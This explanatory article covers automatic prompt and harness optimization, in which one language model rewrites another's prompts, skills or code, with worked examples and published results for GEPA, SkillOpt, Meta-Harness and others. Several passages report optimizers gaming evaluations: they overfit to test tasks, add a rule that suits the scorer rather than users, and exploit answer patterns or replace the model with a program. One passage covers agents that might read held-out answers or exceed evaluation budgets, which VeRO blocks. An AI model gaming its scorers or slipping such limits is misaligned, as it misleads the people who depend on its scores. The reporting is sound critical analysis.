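# Self-improving AI agents: what happens when one model is asked to improve another model's prompts

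## What does it mean to ask one model to improve another model's prompts?

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Companies that build on one usually change its prompt, the written instructions it receives before each task, and rarely change the model itself. A prompt for a customer-service system might state the refund policy, list the cases that need a manager and specify the answer's format. In automatic prompt optimization, a second language model reviews how the first one did on a set of test tasks and proposes a better prompt. The same idea applies to agents, which are language models that work through a task in several steps and use tools such as a database search.

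### The routine by hand

Asking one model to improve another model's prompts automates a routine that developers already follow. They write a prompt and run the model on an evaluation, which is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring each attempt. They then read the traces of the failed attempts, edit the prompt and run the evaluation again. A trace is the full record of one attempt, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls, what the tools returned and the final answer.

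Microsoft's *The agent optimization loop and how we built it in Foundry* describes how fixing one failure in a prompt can cause others. In its example, an agent approves or refuses business trips, with tools for looking up the travel policy, checking a department's budget and finding other flights. The finance department notices that the agent approved a $4,800 trip without a vice-president's sign-off. According to the trace, the agent never called the budget tool. The developer adds a rule about cost thresholds, and that case passes, but the agent now sends every emergency trip to a manager, though it used to handle those trips correctly. A different wording fixes the emergency trips but breaks two other scenarios.

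Microsoft's *Agent optimizer overview* calls this manual loop "slow, subjective" and unable to scale. Victor Dibia, a Microsoft Research engineer, similarly writes in the abstract for the QCon AI talk *Agents That Improve Over Time* (2026) that the routine works for one agent but becomes untenable for a fleet. Microsoft has an optimizer to promote, but the complaint is plausible. Instructions interact, so every edit requires rerunning all the tasks, and a person can read only so many traces in a day.

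### The same routine with a model as editor

The automated loop has two main roles. The target model does the tasks, following the instructions that the loop tries to improve. The optimizer model reads the results and proposes new instructions. *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) calls them the "backbone LLM" and the "optimizer LLM", while Microsoft's engineers call the optimizer a reflector. One model can fill both roles. When an answer can't be checked exactly, as with the tone of a letter, another language model, the judge, scores it. An ordinary program connects the parts, adds up the scores and keeps or discards each rewrite.

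The prompt is part of the harness, which is everything around the target model's weights: prompts, tools, memory and the code that calls the model. Some optimizers also edit other parts of the harness. Microsoft's optimizer, for instance, can reword the descriptions of an agent's tools.

Suppose a software company wants a model to sort support tickets into four groups: billing, technical, account and cancellation. It has 260 old tickets labeled by its own staff, which it randomly divides into 30 for training, 30 for validation and 200 for a held-out test. The starting prompt is: "Read the ticket and answer with one of the four labels."

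1. The program runs the target model on the training tickets, and 21 of the 30 answers match the staff's labels. On the validation tickets 20 of 30 match.
2. The optimizer model receives the prompt and the nine failed training traces. In five of them a customer wants to cancel because of a wrong charge, and the target model answered "billing" where staff had written "cancellation". The optimizer model proposes an extra sentence: "If the customer asks to end the subscription, answer cancellation, whatever the reason."
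3. The program tries the new prompt on the validation tickets. It gets 24 right, four more than before, so the program keeps the edit.
4. A second round starts from the new prompt, which gets 26 training tickets right. One of the four remaining failures came from a customer on the Pro Annual plan who could not log in. The optimizer model proposes: "Tickets that mention the Pro Annual plan are account tickets." The training score rises to 27, but the validation score drops to 22, because other Pro Annual customers write about invoices and crashes. The program discards the edit.
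5. The company stops the loop and runs the starting prompt and the surviving prompt on the 200 held-out tickets.

| Prompt | Training (of 30) | Validation (of 30) | Held-out test (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 21 | 20 | 136 |
| With the cancellation rule (kept) | 26 | 24 | 150 |
| With the Pro Annual rule added (discarded) | 27 | 22 | not run |

The validation score rose by 13 percentage points and the held-out score by 7. The company should expect a gain of about 7 points. In a set of 30 tickets, each ticket is worth 3.3 points, and a score near 70% has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 30), or about 8 points. With 200 tickets, the standard error is about 3 points.

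The three sets have to stay separate because the first two lose their value as measurements once the loop has used them, and only the held-out tasks have no influence on the prompt. The optimizer model has seen the training tasks and can write their answers into the prompt, as it did with the Pro Annual rule. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports a similar case, in which an optimized prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then 195 by adding lessons about individual tasks. The validation set catches such edits, but it is also used to pick the winning prompt, which probably had some luck on those 30 tickets.

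*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) tested almost exactly this loop on six sets of questions, from arithmetic to fact-checking. The optimizer had three rounds and 100, 200 or 300 examples, half for training and half for validation. Another 200 questions per set were kept for the final test. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, both rewrote the prompts and answered the questions. The optimized prompts averaged between 74.0% and 74.25% on the test questions, compared with 74.5% for the starting prompt. Three rounds with a weak optimizer are little evidence of what the method can achieve, but they show that a loop can run as designed and select its best validation prompt each time without improving the average score.

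### What changes and what stays fixed

Prompt optimization changes the instructions a model follows on every later task, whereas asking a chatbot to check its answer and try again revises only that answer. *ContraPrompt* (Rishav, Pujari and Rastogi, 2026) uses retries to improve the prompt itself. When a model fails a task, it receives feedback and tries again. If the retry succeeds, the method compares the traces of the two attempts and turns the difference into rules for the prompt.

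Both kinds of revision need information from outside the model. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) cites earlier research in which models could not reliably correct themselves from their own feedback alone, especially on code. Chen (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, tested this directly for lasting instructions. Models repeatedly rewrote "skills", documents in which experts explain how to do a job, without tasks, runs or judgments to guide them. The rewritten skills made agents perform worse with every model and on every benchmark tested. On SkillsBench, the average loss after thirty rounds was 15 points. The rewriting moved the documents towards what the model would have written anyway, and expert knowledge the model would not have supplied was lost first. The loop therefore depends on evaluation to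 guide its changes, and a model told only to "improve this prompt" may well make it worse.

Prompt optimization also differs from training, which adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Fine-tuning is further training for a particular job. Prompt optimization leaves the weights fixed, so deleting the new text restores the old behaviour. The 30 tickets are called a "training set", a term borrowed from machine learning, but the target model doesn't learn from them.

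### What its advocates hope for

Wang (2026) states the hope in *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?*: "An agent can get better at its job without a new model." The more specific claims are about cost, access and labour.

The best-known argument that improving prompts can take fewer runs than training weights comes from *GEPA* (2025), by Agrawal, Tan, Soylu and colleagues. It presents an optimizer that repeatedly rewrites prompts after reading traces, the records of the target model's attempts. Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train weights from scores, reduces each attempt to a number. A trace contains far more, including error messages and the step where the reasoning went wrong, and a language model can read all of it. Each rollout (one run of the target model on one task) should therefore teach more. With Qwen3 8B, a small open model, *GEPA* reports an average gain of 6% over a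 reinforcement-learning method across six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. Microsoft says a run of its commercial optimizer takes 5 to 20 minutes.

The result is also plain text, so a developer can read the new rule, compare it with the old one and delete it. This gets harder when a prompt reaches 195 lines, but a developer can't review a table of changed weights this way at all. Because the loop only needs to send text to the target model and read its replies, it works on models whose owners keep the weights private. Salesforce, which sells agents to businesses, notes that most enterprises do not retrain a frontier model themselves, and claims that an agent with frozen weights can still improve "more than you'd expect".

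Advocates disagree most about whether the loop can run without a person. Salesforce considers manual approval workable for one or two agents but says 10 to 100 agents require "governed autonomy". OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* lets developers either approve each change or have the system write, test and deploy changes itself. Microsoft requires a developer's approval because it has found that its reflector sometimes proposes fixes that pass the evaluation but do damage on inputs the evaluation doesn't include.

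### A documented example

OpenAI and the consultancy Bain have published a loop of this kind, with its code and logs, in the OpenAI "cookbook" *Self-Evolving Agents*, a worked example for developers to adapt. The target model, GPT-5, summarizes sections of the paperwork that drug companies send to regulators. The data are about 70 sections from a sample filing for an injectable drug, and the starting prompt is just an instruction to act as a summarization assistant and produce a summary.

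In OpenAI's cookbook, an agent writes summaries, and human reviewers or an automated judge give feedback on them. A loop then uses that feedback to generate and test new prompts until one scores above a target, such as 0.8, and becomes the new baseline. If no prompt passes within a set number of retries, such as ten, engineers receive an alert. OpenAI recommends human reviewers for production and for pilots with subject experts, and the automated judge during development, when speed matters more. The fully automated version runs without people, but OpenAI advises having a person approve new prompts in real use.

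Four graders score each summary in that version. One looks for the exact chemical names from the source, one checks that the length is near 100 words, one measures how similar the summary is to the source text, and the last, GPT-4.1, judges the summary using a scoring guide. A summary passes if three of the four graders pass it or if the average score reaches 0.85.

In OpenAI's sample log, the starting prompt averaged 0.805 on the first section but failed because too few graders passed it. Two rewrites later, a prompt averaging 0.762 met the three-grader rule, and the loop carried it forward instead of the one with the higher average. After five sections, the loop finished with its fifth rewrite, which averaged 0.802 over the three sections where it ran. The loop never ran the starting prompt on those three sections, so the log contains no comparison between the first prompt and the last.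 OpenAI nonetheless concludes from it that the self-evolving prompt "worked". The final prompt also forbids the summarizer to "paraphrase, summarize, interpret" and requires output "identical in informational content and structure to the input". These are strange instructions for a tool meant to shorten documents, though less strange given that the graders reward exact names and similarity to the source.

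OpenAI acknowledges that this loop, which tests each edit only on the section that prompted it, risked overfitting to the graders' immediate feedback. To address this, OpenAI adds a second version that uses GEPA, and says it trained candidates on one dataset and validated them on another. In the code, however, the validation set is the first tenth of the training set, and there is no held-out test. The cookbook explains the mechanics well, but it provides no evidence that either final prompt would do better on a new section.

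### Three meanings of "improved"

Someone who reports that a loop improved an agent may mean that the score rose on the tasks the loop used, as it did from 20 to 24 on the validation set in the ticket example. They may mean that the score rose on new tasks of the same kind, from 136 to 150 of the held-out tickets. Or they may mean that the agent did better in actual use, with customers reaching the right team sooner and staff re-sorting fewer tickets by hand.

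The first can happen without the second, as with the prompt full of lessons about single tasks. The second can also happen without the third, because the staff's old labels may contain mistakes that the new prompt copies, or because the score may count a missed cancellation the same as a misfiled invoice when the cancellation costs the company far more. Even on one set of tasks, whether a new prompt looks better can depend on the measure. In a sample results table from Microsoft, the recommended candidate raises the average score from 0.76 to 0.80 but lowers the share of individual scores that meet their pass mark from 83% to 80%.

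Evidence for the third meaning has to come from real use, and there is less of it than for the others. Microsoft is building a way to send a fraction of live traffic to a new version and compare it with the old one. This would test the new version on real tasks, but Microsoft plans to score the results with the same evaluators that selected that version.

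## How does the loop search for a better prompt?

In the ticket example, the optimizer model read nine failed attempts and could add a sentence to one prompt. Optimization methods differ mainly in what information the optimizer model gets about earlier attempts and what it may change. In 2022, optimizers got a few examples and wrote a short instruction. Some 2026 optimizers can search the full logs of every earlier attempt and rewrite the program that surrounds the target model.

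### Early methods

APE (2022) gives the optimizer model a few inputs with their correct outputs and prompts it for instructions that would produce those outputs. A program scores the proposed instructions on example tasks and keeps the best. In this basic form, the optimizer model isn't given the scores, so it can't use them to improve its proposals.

OPRO (2023) adds a memory by showing the optimizer model earlier prompts with their scores. The model then has to write a prompt that will score higher. If prompts that ask for step-by-step work have scored well, it can write another of that kind. But it can't tell from a score of 62% which tasks failed, or why.

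In ProTeGi (2023) and TextGrad (2024), the optimizer model looks at what went wrong, writes down what is at fault in the prompt, and then rewrites the prompt to fix it. This written criticism takes the place of the gradient that engineers calculate when they train a model's weights, which gives the direction to shift each weight to reduce the error. The methods need a substitute because words can't be shifted by small numerical amounts. TextGrad can also pass criticism back through a chain of model calls, using a criticism of the final answer to produce one of the prompt for an earlier step.

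DSPy (2023) is a programming framework for systems that make several model calls. The developer states what each call receives and returns, and an optimizer fills in the prompts. One of its optimizers, MIPROv2 (2024), searches over instructions and worked examples together. It writes candidate instructions and collects sets of examples from runs in which the system succeeded. The configuration that *GEPA* used for comparison had 18 of each, or 324 combinations for a single prompt. Testing them all would take too many model calls, so MIPROv2 uses a statistical method called Bayesian optimization to choose the next combination based on the scores so far.

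Worked examples can convey a format or a way of reasoning that is hard to put into a rule. But they are long, and the target model has to process them on every call. The guesses about what to try next depend only on scores, so error messages from failed runs don't affect them.

### GEPA, step by step

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, combines written criticism with a pool of competing prompts. It starts by running the original prompt on every validation task and storing each score. Then it repeats these steps:

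1. The program chooses a parent from the pool of prompts.
2. It runs the parent on a minibatch, a small random sample of training tasks. In the published experiments this was three tasks. The scoring code returns a number and, where it can, a comment, such as a compiler's error message or a list of documents that a search missed.
3. If the system has several prompts, the program picks one to change, taking them in turn.
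4. The optimizer model reads that prompt with the traces, scores and comments, works out what went wrong and writes a new version.
5. The program runs the new version on the same three tasks. If the score does not rise, it discards the rewrite.
6. If the score rises, the program runs the new version on all the validation tasks, stores each score and adds the prompt to the pool.

When the agreed number of rollouts runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

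*GEPA* gives an example from HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The system searches once, summarizes what it found and then writes a second search query. The starting prompt for that second query was a one-line instruction to produce a query from the question and the summary. GEPA's version explains that the second search should find what the first one missed, and warns against paraphrasing the question. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question asks about the wider region, the prompt says to search for the region, and includes the sample query "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

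The advice about regions could help with many questions, but the Madeira query looks like a leftover from one training task. GEPA's standing instruction encourages such details by telling the optimizer model to "identify all niche and domain specific factual information about the task" and include it. These facts help when the target model lacks them and will need them again, but otherwise they fill the prompt with trivia.

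The three-task test in step 5 takes little compute but is crude. If the target model solves each task half the time and a rewrite makes no difference, the rewrite will still beat its parent by luck about 34% of the time. A rewrite that lifts the success rate from 50% to 70% will pass only 54% of the time. The loop therefore rejects many good rewrites and relies on the validation run to catch the useless ones that pass.

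### Why a prompt with a lower average can survive

*GEPA* chooses each parent from a Pareto front, which holds the prompts that have the best score on at least one validation task and that no other prompt dominates. One prompt dominates another if it scores at least as high on every task and higher on at least one. A search that always chooses the best prompt so far can get stuck. In one run in the paper, such a search found a good rewrite at once, then used the rest of its budget on failed attempts to improve it.

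Suppose a company wants better replies to customer emails, and a judge scores four test replies from 0 to 10.

| Prompt | Late delivery | Lost password | Wrong size | Refund dispute | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 7.0 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 5.5 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 6.25 |

Prompt C ties for the best score on the lost password, but GEPA drops it from the front because prompt A matches or beats it on every task. Prompt B has the lowest average of the three but stays because no other prompt handles the refund dispute well. GEPA then picks the next parent at random from the remaining prompts, weighting each by the number of tasks it leads. A leads on three and B on one, so A has a 75% chance of being picked and B has a 25% chance.

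B probably contains something useful about refunds that A lacks. A rewrite that starts from B can keep that part and fix the rest. A loop that ranked prompts by average score would instead keep C, which is nearly a copy of A. GEPA still chooses the final prompt by average score, so B itself won't be chosen unless its average rises.

The weakness is that B's 9 may be luck. With hundreds of validation tasks and one run on each, some prompts will lead on a task by chance, and the search will spend rollouts on them. The method still did better on average than two alternatives when its developers tested it with Qwen3 8B on four benchmarks, changing only the rule for choosing parents. Sampling from the front raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always taking the best prompt and 5.1 for keeping the top four. On IFBench, which tests whether a model obeys exact instructions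 about its output, always taking the best prompt lowered the score from 36.9 to 30.4.

GEPA has an optional extra step, called Merge, for systems with several prompts. If one line of descent has improved the query-writing prompt and another has improved the summarizing prompt, Merge combines both improved prompts in one system. It raised the average score by 1.1 points with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and lowered it by 2.5 points with Qwen3 8B.

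### GEPA's results against training and MIPROv2

In 2025, *GEPA* mainly compared its method with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO runs the target model several times on the same task and adjusts the model's weights to favour attempts that scored above the group's average. The table gives *GEPA*'s figures for Qwen3 8B on six benchmarks.

| Method | Average score | Rollouts per benchmark |
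|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 45.2 | none |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 2,270 to 6,926 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | 24,000 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 1,839 to 7,051 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six benchmarks. The exception was AIME-2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, where GRPO scored 38% and GEPA 32%. With GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA raised the average score from 53.0 to 65.2, while MIPROv2 reached 58.7 and TextGrad 59.1 with similar numbers of rollouts.

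The claim of "up to 35 times fewer rollouts" comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts and GRPO used 24,000. But GEPA's complete run there took 3,593 rollouts, because nobody could know at rollout 678 that no better prompt would follow. Over complete runs, GEPA used about a sixth as many rollouts as GRPO on average. GRPO also scored lower on IFBench than the untrained model, at 35.9 against 36.9, so the ratio of 35 compares GEPA with a training run that made the model worse. Getting a higher average score with a sixth of the rollouts is still a good result, though it comes from GEPA's own developers, who tuned GRPO by hand and ran it on one small model.

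### SkillOpt: small edits to one document

GEPA's optimizer model can replace a whole prompt at once, and may lose a rule that was working. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) limits how much its optimizer model can change at a time. The system improves a single skill document, which the target model reads before each task.

In each step, the target model attempts 40 training tasks. The optimizer model reads the successes and failures separately, in groups of eight, to look for recurring errors. It proposes edits that add, delete or replace a passage, then merges duplicates and ranks the edits. The program applies at most four edits, a limit that falls to two during the run. It then tests the edited skill on a validation set (called the "selection set") and accepts the change only if the score is strictly higher than before.

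The system stores rejected edits in a buffer, along with the drop in score each one caused. The optimizer model reads this buffer in later steps, so it should be less likely to propose the same edits again. After each pass through the training data, the system runs the previous skill and the current one on the same 20 tasks. The optimizer model sees which results improved and which got worse, then writes longer-term advice into a part of the document that ordinary edits cannot change.

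Few changes survive all this. In six runs with GPT-5.5 in both roles, Yang and colleagues accepted between one and four updates per skill. The final documents ran from 379 to 1,995 tokens (words or parts of words), which a person can read in a few minutes. One accepted rule for spreadsheet tasks is to write computed values into cells even when the request mentions formulas, because the scoring program reads the values. A user who wanted a working formula might not consider this an improvement.

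It is less clear which parts of the design matter. Removing the buffer lowered scores by 1.6, 4.6 and 2.4 points on three benchmarks, and removing the limit on edits lowered them by 2.5, 1.8 and 4.0. These differences are small compared with the variation in the same experiments. On LiveMathematicianBench, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, the score with the default limit of four edits was 61.3 in one comparison and 56.5 in another. A limit of 16 edits did about as well as the default. The only large effect came from removing both the comparison between passes and the optimizer model's private notes on what had worked, which cut the spreadsheet score from 77.5 to 55.0 but barely changed the scores on the other two benchmarks.

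*SkillOpt-Lite* (Shen, Li and Zhang, 2026) removes most of this machinery, including the buffer, the grouping and the comparison between passes. It saves each trace as a file and lets the optimizer model look through the files itself. The paper reports better results than the full version, with an average of 69.7 against 57.1 on spreadsheets. SkillOpt-Lite keeps the validation test, which is the part of SkillOpt with the best evidence behind it. In a pilot experiment without validation, a coding assistant read one batch of traces and edited the skill. The result beat the full SkillOpt on two of four benchmarks, but on spreadsheets it was worse than the skill the assistant had started from.

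Even strict acceptance can let in useless edits by chance. When the selection set is large enough to make ties rare, an edit with no effect on performance has a nearly even chance of scoring higher than the old skill did on an ordinary run. Each lucky acceptance raises the score to beat, which makes another less likely, but it also leaves a useless rule in the document. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) recommends keeping the old skill unless the gain is larger than selection alone would produce.

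*AtomSearch* (2026) requires more evidence before an edit is tested. Each edit must cite failed attempts that share a cause, and at least one successful attempt whose behaviour it must preserve. For Microsoft's travel agent, a new rule about expensive trips would have to cite a trip that the agent already handled correctly, perhaps an emergency. A program checks that the cited attempts exist and belong to the right groups. It can't check whether the diagnosis is right, so a plausible but wrong one can still reach testing.

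### Coding agents as optimizers

In GEPA and the full SkillOpt, an ordinary program decides what the optimizer model reads. A coding agent is a language model with tools for searching folders, running commands and editing files, so it can decide for itself what to read and can change the code around the target model as well as the prompt.

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) saves the code, scores and traces of every earlier candidate harness in a folder and gives Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, free access to it. The agent chooses what to read and which candidate to start from, then writes new harnesses. A program tests them and adds the results to the folder. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

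Lee and colleagues estimate that testing one candidate can produce up to 10 million tokens of logs, compared with about 8,000 in GEPA's experiments and 2,000 in OPRO's. No model could read 10 million tokens at once, so the agent searches the logs by keyword. In the most demanding setting, it opened a median of 82 files per round.

The history lets the optimizer compare earlier candidates, which it could not do if it saw only the latest one. In one of their runs on TerminalBench-2, a benchmark of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, the optimizer's first two candidates each combined a sensible fix to the program with a change in the prompt's wording, and both scored worse. The optimizer identified the wording change they shared as a possible cause and tested the program fixes without it. It then tried a safer change that only added to the existing harness, and this became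 the best candidate of the run.

Lee and colleagues also compared methods on sorting texts into categories, using the same optimizer model and the same number of tests for each. Their best harness scored 56.7% on the tasks used in the search. GEPA's best scored 40.2%, lower than the 44.2% from asking for independent rewrites and keeping the best one. GEPA was designed for prompts, which puts it at a disadvantage here, but the gap is wide. Lee and colleagues attribute it mainly to the agent's access to raw traces.

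The method also has more room to overfit the test. On TerminalBench-2, the search and the final score used the same 89 tasks. Lee and colleagues checked the code for text copied from particular tasks, and they argue that splitting such a small benchmark would have weakened the search. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the target model, the new harness passed 76.4% of the tasks, against 74.7% for the better of the two harnesses it started from. The difference is one or two tasks, and without a held-out set we can't tell whether it would hold on new ones. Their experiments also used only one coding agent as the optimizer. *HERO* (2026) later ran the published code with GPT-5 as the optimizer on four programming benchmarks. Each search ran until it used up its rollout budget, which took 4 to 11 rounds of three candidates each. If no candidate beat the original harness, the procedure kept the original.

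A coding agent with free access to a computer might read the test answers, replace the target model with a stronger one or run far more evaluations than intended. In *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) built a controlled environment to prevent this. It saves every change as a separate version that the agent or a person can inspect and undo. It also blocks access to the held-out tasks and scoring code, prevents the agent from changing the target model, and stops further evaluations once the agent has used its allowance, which was eight in the main study.

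The optimizers in that study were mostly allowed to rewrite the target agent's tools and control code. They still defaulted to changing the prompt, and Ursekar and colleagues found little variety in the optimizers' edits. Allowing more kinds of edits helps less if the optimizer model keeps making the same kind.

In *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent called ReASearch run the whole search. It decides how many training tasks to try, when to run validation and when to return to an earlier prompt. It sees only an overall percentage from validation, so it can't copy details from those tasks. At the end, it uses the complete history of the run to choose the final prompt, and may even write a new one. This could guard against choosing a prompt that scored well on validation once by chance. It could also produce a final prompt that was never validated, which makes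 a held-out test more important.

With the same number of target-model calls, ReASearch scored 1.3 to 1.8 points higher than GEPA on two mathematics benchmarks and HotpotQA, and 11 points higher on Terminal-Bench (53.3% against 42.2%). Each figure is an average of three runs. The comparison doesn't equalize the optimizer model's reading and reasoning, and ReASearch does a lot of both. Over 70% of its tool calls in prompt optimization run analysis code. In these tests, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 mini's HotpotQA score by 2.8 points from a starting score of 63%. GEPA's developers had reported a 31-point gain with the same model, but from a starting score of 38%.

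### Where the money goes

Most rollouts in a GEPA run test prompts that the optimizer model has already written. On HotpotQA, screening a rewrite takes six rollouts, three for the parent prompt and three for the new version. A rewrite that passes is then run on all 300 validation tasks. The budget of 6,871 rollouts for Qwen3 8B therefore allowed at most 21 full validations after the starting prompt's. By comparison, GEPA needed 79 to 737 training rollouts to reach its best prompts.

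A search costs little when the target model is inexpensive. Running GEPA on all six benchmarks with GPT-4.1 mini cost $86, or about $14 per benchmark, and Li and colleagues put a full ReASearch run at under $20. Smaller validation sets would save more, as *GEPA* suggests, but a score on 30 tasks has about three times the standard error of a score on 300, so the loop would keep the wrong prompt more often.

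Testing takes more tokens when agents take many steps per task or read long documents. SkillOpt's runs with GPT-5.5 used between 21 million and 214 million tokens. The run that used the most, on the question-answering benchmark SearchQA, ended with four accepted updates and a skill document of 857 tokens. Yang and colleagues point out that a company only has to run the optimization once, and that the finished skill needs no further calls to the optimizer model.

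The finished skill does, however, affect how many tokens every later task uses. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* found that DeepSeek agents with learned skills read 1.08 to 1.43 times as many input tokens as agents with the starting skill. Yet for seven of the nine skills, the success rate changed by less than it did between repeated runs of the starting skill. Changes in the number of turns the agent took explained 93% of the variation in an edit's effect on tokens, while changes in the skill's length explained 10%. Even a short rule such as "check the result again" can add many tokens, because the agent rereads the conversation so far on every extra turn. Deleting rules would be one remedy, but the three optimizers in that study shortened the skill in only 1 of 59 edits.

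## How far do scores rise, and what decides it?

In controlled comparisons published in 2026, changes in scores on held-out tasks ranged from losses to gains of more than 40 percentage points. The choice of optimizer explains part of that range. Much of the rest depends on how poor the starting prompt or harness was and whether instructions could fix the target model's mistakes.

### One test for five optimizers

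Researchers who introduce an optimizer usually pick their own tasks, starting prompts and budget, so a larger gain may only reflect an easier starting point. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), which extends the VeRO environment, holds these fixed. It gives each optimizer model a coding tool and a harness, a small program that runs a target model on some task. The optimizer may rewrite the harness but not the target model. It gets full results for the training tasks, only an average score for the validation tasks, and nothing for the test tasks. Its budget covers four passes through each of the training and validation sets. Then it nominates one version of the harness, and a separate server runs that version three times on every test task.

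The study covers 111 scored runs on four tasks. OfficeQA has numerical questions about U.S. Treasury bulletins, and BrowseComp-Plus involves research in a fixed collection of documents. Terminal-Bench tasks are done by typing commands, and GAIA has questions for a general assistant.

Because the tasks start from different scores, Ursekar and colleagues report a normalized gain, which is the share of the distance to a perfect score that the optimizer covered:

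g = (new score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

Gain is the fraction of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score that the new version closes, and it is negative if the new version does worse than the old one. On OfficeQA, the starting program scored 0.341 on the test questions, leaving a gap of 0.659. Claude Opus 5, working through the open-source coding tool opencode, achieved an average gain of 0.63, which raised the score by about 0.415 to roughly 0.756. The same gain can describe very different changes, since a rise from 20% to 60% and a rise from 90% to 95% are both gains of 0.5.

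| Optimizer model (with opencode) | OfficeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | Terminal-Bench | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Resolution band | ±0.045 | ±0.066 | ±0.054 | ±0.035 |

The resolution band estimates measurement noise. Ursekar and colleagues scored the same version twice on the same tasks and based the band on the median difference, so a gap smaller than the band may only reflect the target model's inconsistency. GPT-5.6 Terra's gains on BrowseComp-Plus and Terminal-Bench are smaller than the band. The band doesn't account for luck in the choice of test tasks, and Terminal-Bench has only 36. It also doesn't account for variation between searches. Kimi K3's two runs on OfficeQA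 with opencode produced gains of 0.23 and 0.59.

Changing the optimizer model shifted the gain by 0.142 on average, while changing the coding tool shifted it by 0.079. The tool mattered more for some models than for others. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 0.49 on OfficeQA with OpenAI's own Codex, compared with 0.29 with opencode. Newer models tend to be better optimizers. The OfficeQA gain rose with each of five successive GPT releases, from 0.03 to 0.49. Gains for five Claude Opus releases ranged from 0.37 to 0.59 but did not rise steadily.

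### How much of the gain is catching up?

Ursekar and colleagues kept the starting programs simple to leave room for improvement. The OfficeQA program has about 130 lines, three tools and a generic prompt. The GAIA program doesn't work, so any score counts as a gain. For comparison, they ran the same target models in five existing harnesses that nobody had tuned for these tasks. The table compares the best of these harnesses with the best optimized version, whose score is calculated from the reported gain.

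| Task | Starting program | Best optimized version | Best existing harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | 34% | 76% | 73% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 46% | 72% | 70% |
| Terminal-Bench | 24% | 46% | 61% |
| GAIA | 0% | 49% | 51% |

A developer who downloaded the right harness would have done about as well on three tasks and much better on Terminal-Bench, without running a search. Finding the right one takes some testing, because the five harnesses scored between 43% and 70% on BrowseComp-Plus. Still, the 42-point rise on OfficeQA mostly shows how much the starting program lacked. Starting a search from one of the better harnesses would be closer to the position of a company with a working product, but Ursekar and colleagues did not try this.

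The optimizers requested detailed trace records only 16 times, in 7 of the 111 runs. On all four tasks, optimizers that spent a larger share of their actions reading evaluation output tended to improve scores less (correlations between −0.31 and −0.64). This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' view that access to raw traces explained most of Meta-Harness's advantage. But an optimizer may read more because it is stuck, and Ursekar and colleagues suggest that the list of passed and failed tasks may have been enough to locate the problems here.

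Gains were larger when an optimizer tried changes to more parts of the harness, such as the step limit, the retry policy or the way the program extracts an answer. The correlation was positive on every task, ranging from 0.34 to 0.88. Optimizers that tried more kinds of change also rewrote more code, so the effect of variety is hard to separate from the effect of effort.

### Coding agents without a special method

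In *AGL-SKILL*, Tsui, Zhang and Yang (2026) asked whether an optimizer needs a purpose-built search method. They gave ordinary coding agents a target agent, labeled training tasks, a command to measure the score and a budget of $5, $10 or $25. The coding agents were Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in both Codex and GitHub Copilot. The target model was always GPT-5.4 mini.

The table compares their average held-out scores with those of SkillOpt, which had the best or joint best published result on each benchmark.

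| Benchmark | SkillOpt, start to finish | Plain coding agents, start to finish |
|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 36.1 → 47.5 | 27.7 → 69.4 |
| OfficeQA | 22.1 → 48.8 | 32.2 → 53.9 |
| ALFWorld | 73.1 → 85.8 | 57.8 → 99.8 |
| SearchQA | 75.9 → 80.2 | 76.4 → 82.4 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | 14.7 → 32.8 | 26.1 → 64.9 |

The coding agents finished higher in every comparison, but the results aren't directly comparable. Tsui and colleagues took SkillOpt's figures from its developers' paper and did not rerun it. The starting scores differ by as much as 15 points, and SkillOpt's score rose more on OfficeQA. SkillOpt also edits only one document, while the coding agents could change the target agent's code and tools.

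Two of the largest gains came from taking work away from the target model. ALFWorld consists of household tasks described in text, and almost every coding agent replaced the model with an ordinary program that chooses the moves, so the finished agents made no model calls. In most runs on LiveMathematicianBench, the coding agents found patterns in the answer options that made it possible to answer some questions without calling the model. Tsui and colleagues acknowledge that such solutions raise the score without making the agent generally better.

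The edits on the other three benchmarks were ordinary repairs. On spreadsheets, most runs added a retry for when the model's code fails to run. On OfficeQA they cleaned up the answer's format and added model calls, and on SearchQA they changed how the program presents search results to the model. All three optimized agents cost more to run than the originals, even though the coding agents were instructed to keep any increase minimal.

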